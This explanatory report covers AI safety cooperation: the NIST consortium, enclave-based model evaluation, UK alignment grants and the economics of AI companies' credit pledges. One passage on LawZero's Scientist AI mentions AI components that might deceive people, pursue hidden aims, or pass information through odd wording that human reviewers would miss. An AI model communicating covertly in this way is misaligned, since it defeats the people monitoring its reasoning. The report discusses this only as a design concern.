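CAISI is working on this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing with data held by different organisations. They signed a CRADA in March 2026, with OpenMined as the only outside partner, whereas NIST's consortium agreement has many members. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says that they will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards, including some for measuring how AI affects productivity, so not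 all of it concerns safety. The announcement names no AI developer and promises no access to any model.

The work will use PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and AISI, which worked as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator each put their confidential material on their own server, along with an invented version in the same format. One side's material was a model and the other's was a set of test questions.
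2. A researcher used the invented versions to write a program for the test, and submitted it with rules about what could go in, what could come out and when it could run.
3. Both organisations read the program and approved it. Either could have refused.
4. They prepared a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware signed a record of the software loaded there, so that both sides could check that it was the software they had approved.
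5. Each side sent its real material to the enclave in encrypted form. The program ran, the results went only to people authorised to see them, and the enclave shut down and deleted what remained.

The trial used an old public model (GPT-2) and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, and computation took only 71 seconds of that. Getting people to agree took most of the time and would presumably take longer with real secrets.

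PySyft has since protected a proprietary model and unreleased test questions. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, with several partners, including Singapore's AI safety institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the model's answers. Testing a larger model may require many enclaves working together, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between enclaves could leak information about the model.

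The method also requires both sides to trust the hardware and whoever checks its signature, and researchers have broken into earlier kinds of enclave. In the 2024 trial, the researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would often want to hide.

Even an authorised result can reveal private information. Suppose an evaluator asks how many of 100 private conversations mention suicide and learns that 12 do. If the evaluator then asks about 99 of those conversations and the answer is 11, the omitted conversation must mention suicide. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists differential privacy among the techniques that OpenMined's system draws on. This technique adds small random errors to results, which limits what anyone can learn about a single record but makes the results less exact.

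The signed record shows which software ran, but someone still has to check separately that the developer supplied the model its customers use and that a dataset was complete.

The biggest drawback of an enclave for joint development is that the secrecy protecting the test also hides what a developer needs for a repair. Google DeepMind could learn how well its model did, but not which questions it got wrong. The repairs of 2025 depended on the institutes showing the companies exactly what had failed. An enclave would be more useful after a repair, for checking the safeguard on questions its makers had never seen. In principle, the NNSA could use one to run secret prompts through Anthropic's nuclear classifier and find out whether it misses the warning signs that the agency could not share. The government would first have to trust the enclave with classified material, which may be a lot to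 ask.

### Voluntary access and its limits

All this access was voluntary, and the 2025 work shows why that can be an advantage. OpenAI repaired a serious flaw in one business day, without waiting for a regulator's finding. It also gave AISI models with fewer restrictions and the private reasoning of its monitors. A company that expected a fine for every weakness would have good reason to hand over only what the law required. It would also be hard to write a law requiring engineers to build a new test configuration whenever an evaluator had a good idea.

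The main objection is that a company can end the arrangement at any time. No published term prevents this. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point about the independent evaluation firms that OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting, since the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. Neither company's account of the 2025 work mentions refusing a request, but a company would be unlikely to publicize a refusal.

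Even without refusing anything, a company can influence what its partners study by choosing which prototypes to share and when. OpenAI's policies also defined the biological misuse that AISI was looking for. This was reasonable if the aim was to test whether the safeguards worked as OpenAI intended, but it made AISI less likely to find dangers that those policies didn't cover.

In the United States, however, the government has lately seemed the less dependable partner. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously, said the centre's staff had been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry,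 while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI calls for a stronger centre and argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state can match its expertise and access. OpenAI also wants a single national system of safety rules, which would be simpler for it than separate state laws, so its support is partly self-interested. That support is still some evidence that the company values what the government's testers can do.

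A law could require developers to give an institute access to their most capable models before release, and leave deeper cooperation voluntary. Developers could then no longer threaten to withdraw completely, though some might offer only the legal minimum. The law would do little for an institute that lacks the staff to use its access or the freedom to publish what it finds.

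## The NIST consortium: hundreds of members and no patents

CAISI's agreements with Scale AI, OpenMined and the AI developers each have one outside partner. NIST also runs a consortium that companies, universities and non-profits join by signing a standard contract. It began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and became the NIST AI Consortium in 2026. Members work mainly on ways to measure AI systems, and nobody patents what they invent together.

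NIST invited applications through a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. It received more than 600 letters of interest by January 2024, and the consortium opened on 8 February with over 200 members. NIST's first list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with universities, banks, the tractor maker Deere and the New York Public Library.

### One contract for every member

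The consortium had more than 280 members by June 2024 (NIST, 2024). If every pair of 280 organisations signed a separate contract, they would need 39,060 contracts. They need only 280 if each signs with NIST instead, and a common template leaves little to negotiate.

The consortium's template agreement, dated December 2023, is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), so NIST can't give members money. Each member pays $1,000 a year and makes contributions in kind, such as expertise, data, models or meeting space. Fees from 280 members would total $280,000 a year, perhaps enough for one or two researchers, so the consortium depends on the time that members' staff give it.

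Members do the work in groups, and NIST has the final say. Hundreds of organisations with competing interests would rarely all agree, so one body has to decide. But NIST's authority also lets a new administration redirect the consortium, and members who dislike the new direction can do little except leave, on 30 days' notice.

The short notice period makes joining less risky for a company, but it also makes the consortium a poor basis for a long project that relies on one member. For example, if a group built a test around one company's model, that company could withdraw a month later.

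A standard contract still leaves some paperwork. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member must name everyone who takes part, even someone who only helps informally. New people can't start until NIST has returned a signed amendment to the contract, so a university must wait for one even if it wants a doctoral student to help for only a few weeks.

### Inventions, secrets and publications

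The template includes warranty and indemnity clauses, but its rules on inventions are more unusual. In an ordinary CRADA, US law gives the outside partner the option of an exclusive licence to inventions that the laboratory's staff help to make. Consortium members decline any licence option in advance. Their inventions go into the public domain, where anyone can use them without asking or paying.

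Members keep ownership of what they contribute. If a company lends a group its software for testing chatbots, it still owns that software afterwards. This protects the company, but it may limit what the public gets. If the group invents a better way of scoring a chatbot's answers that works only with the company's software, everyone is free to use the invention, but they may have to buy the software first.

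Members mark their proprietary information, and other members receive it only under a separate agreement. A group that includes several rivals probably works mostly with material that nobody minds sharing. A university that wanted to study a developer's usage data would have to negotiate with the developer, as it would if neither belonged to the consortium.

Working with a federal agency also limits confidentiality, because anyone can request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. In March 2025, ADF, a conservative legal group, asked NIST for messages between the AI Safety Institute's staff and consortium members that contained words such as "misinformation" (ADF, 2025). The act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but a routine email about a meeting would not usually qualify for this exemption.

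The consortium publishes collective results after a 30-day review, and members can publish their own results afterwards. Members don't need extra time to file for patents, but this order could still cause problems for universities. A researcher who finishes in March might have to wait until December if the rest of the group is slow.

If testing a specific model raises national security concerns, the contract leaves that testing to a separate agreement. CAISI has agreements covering such work with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

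### Why these terms suit measurement

Suppose five developers each announce that their model refuses 95% of harmful requests, but each used its own questions and its own definition of a refusal. A hospital choosing between the models would need all five to use the same method before it could compare their results. A measurement method becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, so a patent holder who charged for it would discourage adoption and make it less useful to everyone. Companies also lose little by giving such a method away, because they compete on their models, not on how they measure them.

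A company that could sell a safeguard has reason to develop it outside the consortium. Suppose a company would spend $5 million developing a filter and could earn $8 million from it as the only seller. If the design went into the public domain, rivals could offer the same filter without paying to develop it, and competition might push the price so low that the company never recovered its $5 million. The company might still join the consortium, but it would have reason to keep its best ideas for its own product.

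The public domain would suit a safeguard that helps the public but is hard to sell, because free use would help it spread. But someone would still have to pay to develop it, and the membership fees are far too small to cover that.

Publication can also make a safeguard or a test less effective. A detailed description of a filter can help people get around it, and the US nuclear security agency almost certainly would not have given its list of risk indicators to 280 organisations. Test questions like DualChem's also have to stay private, though the consortium could publish the method for such a test and let someone else write the questions and keep them secret.

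### Output in 2024 and 2025

The consortium's first five working groups covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations of what models can do, red teaming, and safety and security. NIST's slides from June 2024 describe the groups as helping to "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. The order gave NIST deadlines for publishing guidance on several of these subjects, so the groups were probably helping with documents NIST already had to write.

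In December 2024 members met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three presentations:

- One group reported findings on a template that organisations could use to share, voluntarily, how they manage the risks of generative AI.
- Another discussed how to evaluate whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. This covered the model's abilities, the ways in which people might misuse them, and the design of the tests.
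- A third assessed the difficulties of protecting models that companies offer as a service against deliberate misuse, and suggested next steps.

The reporting template was the closest of these to a finished product. The misuse work was directly about safeguards, but NIST's summary describes an assessment of the problem and mentions no safeguard that members had built.

Werner (2024) noted in *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* that only members could attend the meeting. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that it was unclear what the consortium had been doing, because NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST did release some documents after Feathers (2024), in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, requested steering committee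 and working group papers under the Freedom of Information Act. The members may therefore have done more than is widely known, but putting inventions in the public domain achieves little if the public can't find out what they are.

In early March 2025, under the Trump administration, NIST sent members a revised contract. According to WIRED's account, reposted as *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*, the contract removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The previous version had encouraged work on finding and fixing discriminatory behaviour in models. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that such directives raised questions about political influence on how NIST studies AI.

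These changes show how much NIST's control over the consortium matters. After the change of president, members could no longer count on the consortium to support work on detecting discrimination, even if the methods were still sound. NIST had expected to accept new applications in 2025, but it did not invite them until the following May. There is little public sign that the consortium completed anything in 2025.

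### The 2026 relaunch

NIST announced the consortium's new name and wider aims on 29 May 2026, though it was already using the name on its website in March. The consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and AI adoption, including the promotion of American technology. FedScoop traced the change to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Existing members had to sign an amendment to their contracts but did not have to reapply.

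The consortium now has six task groups:

| Task group | Planned work |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation "zero drafts" | Write early drafts of standards for testing AI systems, then pass them to the private bodies that set standards |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Support a tool kit for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and effects of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Identify gaps and open questions, and decide which matter most |
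| BENGAL | Work with IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, on problems such as false information, leaks and faulty reasoning in language models |
| Documentation cards | Write standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Share ideas about measuring these risks, restarting an earlier group |

National security research may take place in separate groups. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), the official notice gives NIST sole discretion over who joins these groups and adds further security requirements. The summary also says that joining the consortium is free. If so, NIST has dropped the $1,000 fee, but a third party's summary is weak evidence of a contract's terms. It is also unclear whether the amendment changed the rules on inventions and publication.

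NIST expected the work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. By 20 October it had rewritten the page for applicants to say that the consortium's purpose was to build a measurement science for "super intelligence", a term that also appears in CAISI's new name. NIST now asks applicants for skills such as "Super Intelligence Governance", which suggests that it mostly replaced one term with another. The page lists no results from the new groups, though two months is a short time to produce any. NIST promises members the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes.

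The consortium may also have shrunk. In its plenary announcement, NIST reported more than 290 members, but its list of 20 October 2026 has about 190 entries, including a few duplicates. NIST doesn't explain the difference. Some organisations may have left, let their contracts expire or not yet signed the amendment. Stanford, Princeton and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, appear on the first list but not the latest one. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) are among the additions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are still members.

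### Limits on public statements

The amended contract restricts members to one prescribed paragraph about the consortium, which states that they are working with NIST on a new measurement science and that NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses them. NIST wrote in its guidance, "Any further public statements should not be made." Members may also repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST a draft of any opinion article for clearance before publishing it.

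NIST has good reason to stop companies from advertising their membership as a seal of approval, but a ban on claiming endorsement would be enough. Under the present rule, a researcher apparently needs clearance to say publicly that a task group chose a bad method, even though such criticism would help others decide whether to use the method.

The guidance concerns public messaging and does not explain how the rule applies to research papers. If NIST applied it to them, some universities would find the contract hard to accept. Even if it doesn't, outsiders have to rely on NIST for news of the consortium, and NIST has published little so far, although in March 2026 its website still said the work would be "open and transparent".

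### Joint development or consultation

Members sign a joint research contract and are supposed to contribute data, models and staff as well as opinions. Yet Federal News Network's *Special consortium offers AI-safety advice to government* called the consortium an "advisory group" in 2024, and most of its known work fits that description. Members discussed what NIST should measure and recommend. The reporting template is a modest exception, but there is no public evidence that members built a working safeguard together.

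The new task groups could change this. The tool kit for ARIA and the work on language models for intelligence analysis look most like joint development, because both could produce software. The groups writing draft standards and documentation templates will jointly produce documents. The other two groups mainly plan to pool knowledge and decide what needs attention, which is closer to consultation.

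For now, the consortium is mostly a place to consult on standards, with some joint development of measurement tools. That can still help people who build safeguards, who need agreed ways to tell whether a safeguard works. But CAISI and Scale AI, which is a member, developed DualChem outside the consortium, where two partners could keep the questions secret far more easily than 190 could.

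## The UK's pooled funds: money, computing and model credits

Unlike NIST's consortium, two British arrangements pay for research, with help from AI developers. AISI's Alignment Project gives grants for alignment research. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced on 24 October 2026, will use AI to defend against biological threats. OpenAI gave money to the Alignment Project, but OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new laboratory mostly credits, which are prepaid use of their technology. Credits can cost a company far less than their stated value, and the laboratory can spend them only with the company that gave them.

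### Who pays for the Alignment Project

AISI launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its early partners included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and Canada's AI safety institute. By February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several smaller funders had joined. This brought in another £12 million, for a total of £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

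OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and almost half of the new money. AWS supplies cloud computing for experiments that a university might struggle to afford, private investors offer venture capital to projects that could become businesses, and AISI's own researchers act as advisers. AISI's announcement does not separate cash from computing, so the £27 million may include some services valued at the supplier's own prices.

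The technology news site DIGIT called the fund a rounding error compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable. Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12 billion last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. At that rate, it spent as much as the whole fund (about $36 million) roughly every 26 hours. But much of the research is theoretical, and the main cost of a mathematician's work is their salary. The average grant, about £450,000, could probably pay two or three researchers for a couple of years.

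### From 800 applications to 60 grants

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and the project funded 60. The successful teams work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how the selection worked:

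1. Applicants sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would produce and 200 on the budget.
2. AISI checked that they were eligible, then judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it.
3. Each shortlisted team spent four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert whom AISI assigned to it.
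4. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the full applications. Each funder could also score them by its own criteria.

The timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist. If every applicant used the full word allowance, reviewers had almost a million words to read, so they may not have given much thought to a proposal from an unfamiliar field. Most applicants failed to make the shortlist, but about 60% of those who did won a grant.

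Through the research sponsors, AISI had considerable influence over what the winners proposed. This probably helped economists and physicists who had never worked on AI safety, but it may also have made the proposals more alike. The sponsors did not sit on the panel, so at least they did not judge plans they had helped to write.

### Ownership, publication and payment

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, its funding agreement is standard and not open to negotiation, though applicants could read it in advance. Grantees therefore cannot bargain, as universities often do with sponsors, over who will own the results and how soon the researchers may publish them. Other funders may set their own terms, and companies that apply face additional ones, so two projects in the same round could have different rules on ownership and publication, depending on who pays.

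The application guidance leaves those rules to the agreement, but it includes a question about how applicants will share their findings. A team that planned to keep its results secret would presumably have scored badly. Venture capital could discourage sharing, because investors usually want a start-up to own something that competitors can't freely copy. AISI's announcement of the 60 grants mentions no such investment.

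The grants cover all eligible costs and go to the researchers' host organisation, according to *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones. Waiting for the money is easy for a large university but may be harder for a new non-profit that spends £25,000 a month. In exceptional cases, AISI will consider paying one instalment in advance.

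### What the grants pay for

AISI described three of the projects when it announced the grants. At that stage they were plans, with no findings to report.

LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive people or pursue a hidden aim. A further component tracks the sources of information from the web and how far to trust them. The design depends on the written messages being an accurate record of the reasoning. If the components could pass information in some other way, such as through odd wording, people reading the messages would miss it.

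The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying AI with mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead self-interested parties to behave well. They and their colleagues will model how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time and study what it should remember. Unlike a company, which can't make an employee forget a conversation, a developer can repeat a test without letting the model remember earlier attempts, so it cannot learn which answers please the testers.

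At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Current optimisers produce capable models, but it's hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and a colleague, G. Bruno De Luca, developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The Stanford project will test it at a larger scale and find out whether better prediction also lets researchers steer training towards safer models. Free computing could matter as much as money for a project like this.

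All three are far from a finished safeguard, but OpenAI had reasons to fund such work. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a great deal of computing, while outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any company's plans. Some of those ideas might still be useful if today's methods stop working on more capable systems.

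That is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves the research that needs private models inside the companies that own them. It also means that OpenAI is only a patron of the Alignment Project, since it gives money but does not help make anything. The project comes closer to joint development in other respects, because AISI's researchers and the grantees develop ideas together and AWS contributes computing.

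### The missing second round

In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. *The Alignment Project*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. It doesn't explain the change, but one likely reason is that the first round used up the money, since AISI says it awarded over £27 million, the whole fund.

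The October Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and some of that could pay for another round. Until AISI announces one, a mathematician who became interested in alignment because of the first round has no obvious place to seek funding for their next idea. A two-year grant also gives researchers little reason to leave a secure field if no one can say what will follow it.

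### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The new laboratory will begin by working to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures. This work is at the edge of AI safety because it doesn't change how AI systems behave. It is still relevant to AI safety because AI could help someone cause an outbreak. If a model's safeguards fail, early detection and a quick vaccine would limit the harm.

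Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists what each partner has promised:

| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support |
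| Google DeepMind | Scientists for joint research; it "will look to provide" access to its Gemini and specialised science models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI models for biology, and technical expertise |

Some press reports give these sums in euros. For example, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) equates the government's 100 million euros with $134 million, but that is the dollar value of £100 million.

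The laboratory will be an independent non-profit, and the government wants philanthropists to support it too. It will work with the public bodies responsible for human health, animal health and defence science. If Anthropic's engineers and Google DeepMind's scientists help its staff build detection tools, this will be fully joint development.

Stan (2026) noted in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government named no director, site or start date and gave no period for its £100 million. The funding would come to £25 million a year over four years, but only £10 million a year over ten. The announcement also leaves out who will own the laboratory's inventions and how the companies valued their credits.

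### What £100 million of credits costs

The government says the laboratory has up to £300 million in backing, a figure that combines £100 million in money with £200 million that is mostly credits. Credits are not equivalent to money, because a company that gives them pays only for the computing people use, and its list price normally includes a margin above the cost of that computing.

Suppose a company gives a laboratory credits worth £100 million at list price. Serving a request (running the model to answer it) costs the company 40% of the list price, and the laboratory uses half the credits before they expire. The company then spends £20 million to serve requests priced at £50 million. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, all of which are invented.

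| Share of credits used | Serving cost 20% of list price | Serving cost 40% | Serving cost 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £5 million | £10 million | £15 million |
| 50% | £10 million | £20 million | £30 million |
| 100% | £20 million | £40 million | £60 million |

If the laboratory would otherwise have bought £10 million of credits, the company also loses £6 million of profit on that sale, and the total cost of the gift rises from £20 million to £26 million. A shortage of computing raises the cost more. If every request from the laboratory displaced one from a paying customer, £50 million of use would cost the company £50 million in lost sales. If the company's computers would otherwise have been idle, the gift might cost it little more than the electricity.

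In the same example, the laboratory would have bought £10 million of the use anyway, so that part is worth as much to it as cash. The other £40 million of use is worth less than its price, because the laboratory would not have paid that much for it. If each pound of this extra use were worth 50p, the whole gift would be worth £30 million to the laboratory, compared with the £100 million announced and the £26 million it cost the donor.

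List price is a doubtful measure of the credits' value, since large customers often pay less. Anthropic's 40% discount for American governments, if it applied here, would cut the price of £100 million of credits to £60 million. The company's pledge to the laboratory also includes technical support. This is probably the part of the pledge with a stated value closest to its cost, because the company has to pay its engineers' salaries in full.

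Whether the laboratory will use most of its credits depends on how its scientists use AI models. If it had 100 scientists for five years, £200 million of credits would come to £400,000 per scientist a year. Someone who asks a model questions all day would find it very hard to spend that much, but a team that left hundreds of AI agents analysing genetic sequences overnight might do so easily.

The offer can still be good for the public, because a gift that costs the donor little can be very useful and the laboratory does not have to give up any cash to receive it. But the laboratory has to pay for its staff, equipment and buildings out of the £100 million, unless philanthropists add to it, so the £300 million should not be treated as its budget.

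### Access that is not for sale

The most valuable part of the companies' offer may be access to models that they do not sell to everyone. A scientist designing a vaccine against a dangerous virus asks many of the same questions as someone trying to make the virus more harmful, and strict safeguards on a public model may block both. Under "trusted access", a company checks who the users are and then lets them do work that it would otherwise block. Without such an agreement, even a well-funded laboratory could have its most important requests blocked.

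Trusted access is separate from the credits, although the companies offer them together. A company could grant trusted access but charge for every request, or it could give away credits for a model that blocks questions about viruses. Paid trusted access would often be more useful for biosecurity research.

Credits have some advantages over cash. Because they cost the donor less than their list price, a company may donate computing worth much more than the cash it would give. Researchers who do not have to justify each request may also try ideas that are unlikely to work. If a model can screen 10,000 possible drug molecules for £50,000, a careful manager with a cash budget might approve only the most promising thousand. A manager with credits that would otherwise expire has no reason to leave any out.

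### Dependence on a supplier

A laboratory that builds its tools around one company's model will find it hard to switch to another. Its staff will have written instructions that suit that model, learned which mistakes it makes, and checked its results against laboratory experiments. A different model may respond differently to the same instructions, so they would have to repeat much of this work.

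When the credits run out, the laboratory would have to pay to continue using what it used to get free. If it has been using £10 million of credits a year and has an annual cash budget of £20 million, the same usage at list price would take half that budget. The supplier would be in a strong position to set the price because it would know roughly how much it would cost the laboratory to leave. A company might reasonably regard the original credits as an investment in a future customer.

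Developers also regularly retire old models. A system for spotting outbreaks might become less accurate when its underlying model is replaced, so the laboratory would have to retest the system each time.

Relying on American companies adds a political risk. A clash between Anthropic and the US government took the company's models offline in 2026. It had nothing to do with Britain, but it would have affected a British laboratory that used only those models. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which covers the wider package that includes the laboratory, quotes the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The laboratory's two largest donors of technology are American, though it will not rely entirely on overseas technology because Basecamp Research is British.

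Having several suppliers is the best protection in the present design. If the laboratory tests each important tool on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it can switch between them and has some bargaining power. Testing each tool twice takes staff time, though, which the credits can't pay for. General computing credits may also let researchers run software of their own choice, whereas model credits buy only the use of the donor's models. OpenAI's pledge includes both kinds, but the government has not said in what proportion.

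### The Genesis Mission Consortium

The United States is collecting the same kind of contributions on a larger scale. Eleven companies have promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium that supports the Genesis Mission. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

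At the exchange rate that CNA used, the American total is about £1.8 billion, nine times what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the British laboratory. Most of the difference comes from the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which account for more than 60% of the American total. Nvidia has separately pledged $250 million of computing to AI safety research in the UK. The two AI developers' pledges to Britain and America are closer in size. OpenAI's £100 million for Britain is worth about $134 million, two thirds of its American pledge. Anthropic has offered Britain up to the same amount, compared with $150 million for Genesis.

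Those pledges to Genesis have to serve many sciences and more than a dozen federal agencies, while the British laboratory can use all of its credits for biosecurity and could easily have more than it needs. Both sets of figures presumably rest on the companies' own valuations, so the comparison shows relative size better than real cost.

### Company influence over the research

One objection to both British arrangements is that companies could influence research into the risks their own products create, even without giving orders. A funder can favour some topics over others, and researchers who hope for more support may avoid questions that would embarrass it.

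The Alignment Project has fairly good defences against this. A government institute runs it, the money comes from more than a dozen funders, and a panel assesses the full applications. OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection and only paid for additional projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is plausible because applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced the grant. Without OpenAI's money, the project would have been smaller by about 12 average grants out of 60, but it would have continued.

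These defences have some gaps. Each funder can score applications by its own criteria, so a company can favour research it likes. The guidance also asks applicants to consider how their work fits the needs of industry or regulators, which might disadvantage a project arguing that developers should stop training larger models. AISI also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, since it relies on their voluntary cooperation to test their models.

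Advisers, as well as companies, can have influence. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and the non-profit he founded won a grant. Such overlaps may be unavoidable in a field with so few senior researchers, and nothing suggests that he took part in the decision. But the application guidance does not explain how the project handles advisers' links to applicants, and a published rule would help.

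The laboratory is more exposed to company influence, because two companies account for two thirds of its headline sum and some of the support is in credits. Once OpenAI's £5.6 million is in a common fund, it can pay for any project, including one that uses a competitor's model or no AI at all. Credits make one method free while the others remain at full price. Suppose the laboratory could look for new outbreaks either by having a model read hospital reports, for £1 million in credits, or by collecting sewage samples, for £1 million in cash. Even without pressure from the company, its director would be tempted to choose the model, even if the samples gave an earlier warning.

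Trusted access creates another pressure, because the companies can presumably withdraw it. The laboratory's mission includes biological risks that AI makes possible, so its scientists might discover that a supplier's model gives dangerous help. They would then have to report a fault in a product on which their other work depends. AISI is less likely to face this problem in the same form, because its main job is testing models and the developers it works with expect criticism. The laboratory will also help the medicines regulator prepare rules for drugs designed with AI, and companies that sell AI to drug makers have a commercial interest in those rules.

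The government's main safeguards are the laboratory's independence and a scientific advisory committee with members from universities, industry and charities. The government has not yet named the members or said whether they will have any power over the research programme. The committee would be a poor check on the two suppliers if their employees sat on it. The companies and the government have close links; Matt Clifford, who welcomed the laboratory on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. These links are a good reason to publish the terms, though they are not evidence of anything improper.

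Contracts with the suppliers could deal with much of this by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the laboratory publishes, and setting the price it will pay once the credits run out. The laboratory could also charge its own teams a realistic price for credits, so that a scientist choosing between the model and the sewage samples would have to compare what each can detect.

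## Universities and AI companies: memberships, fellowships and joint experiments

A company can support university research without taking part in it. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years to study the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Nvidia says most of it will go to the wider UK research community. The rest will support Imperial College London and two laboratories: BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, and SOFAIR, led by University College London.

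At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, $50 million would buy 20 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,300 chips for a year. Unlike model credits, the chips would let researchers train their own models and study the weights. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* points out that Britain has no major AI developer, so its universities have few other sources of computing on this scale.

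Nvidia will pay for the computing through British cloud companies in its partner network. The gift may cost it more than lending idle machines would, although some of the money will probably return as chip orders. Nvidia still has to choose the providers and agree commercial terms, and it hasn't explained how researchers will apply or who will pick the projects. It expects some projects to use OpenShell, its software for running agents securely. This gives Nvidia mild influence over the research, but a safeguard that worked only with OpenShell would be of little use to people who run agents on other software.

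### Stanford's membership programme

Membership involves more contact. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, part of the university's engineering school, has more than 16 affiliated faculty and over 30 graduate students. Its research covers self-driving cars, aircraft and medical robots as well as language models. Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) offers companies three levels of membership:

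| | Supporter | Associate | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | $50,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Talks, annual summit, logo on display | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with recruiting students and researchers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arranged meetings with faculty | No | Yearly | More often |
| Research themes the company can engage with | None | One | Two |
| Support for named research or a named scholar | No | No | Yes |
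| Sending a visiting scholar | No | Optional extra | Optional extra |

The centre would like members to stay for three years, which would cost a strategic member $900,000, but they renew annually. In February 2026 it listed three members: the consultancy Accenture, NRI, and Torc Robotics, which makes self-driving lorries. None of them is an AI developer. NRI is an associate member, so the three would bring in at most $750,000 a year if the other two paid the top fee. The centre also has federal sponsors and has had support from companies such as Ford, Siemens and IBM, so it doesn't depend on membership fees alone.

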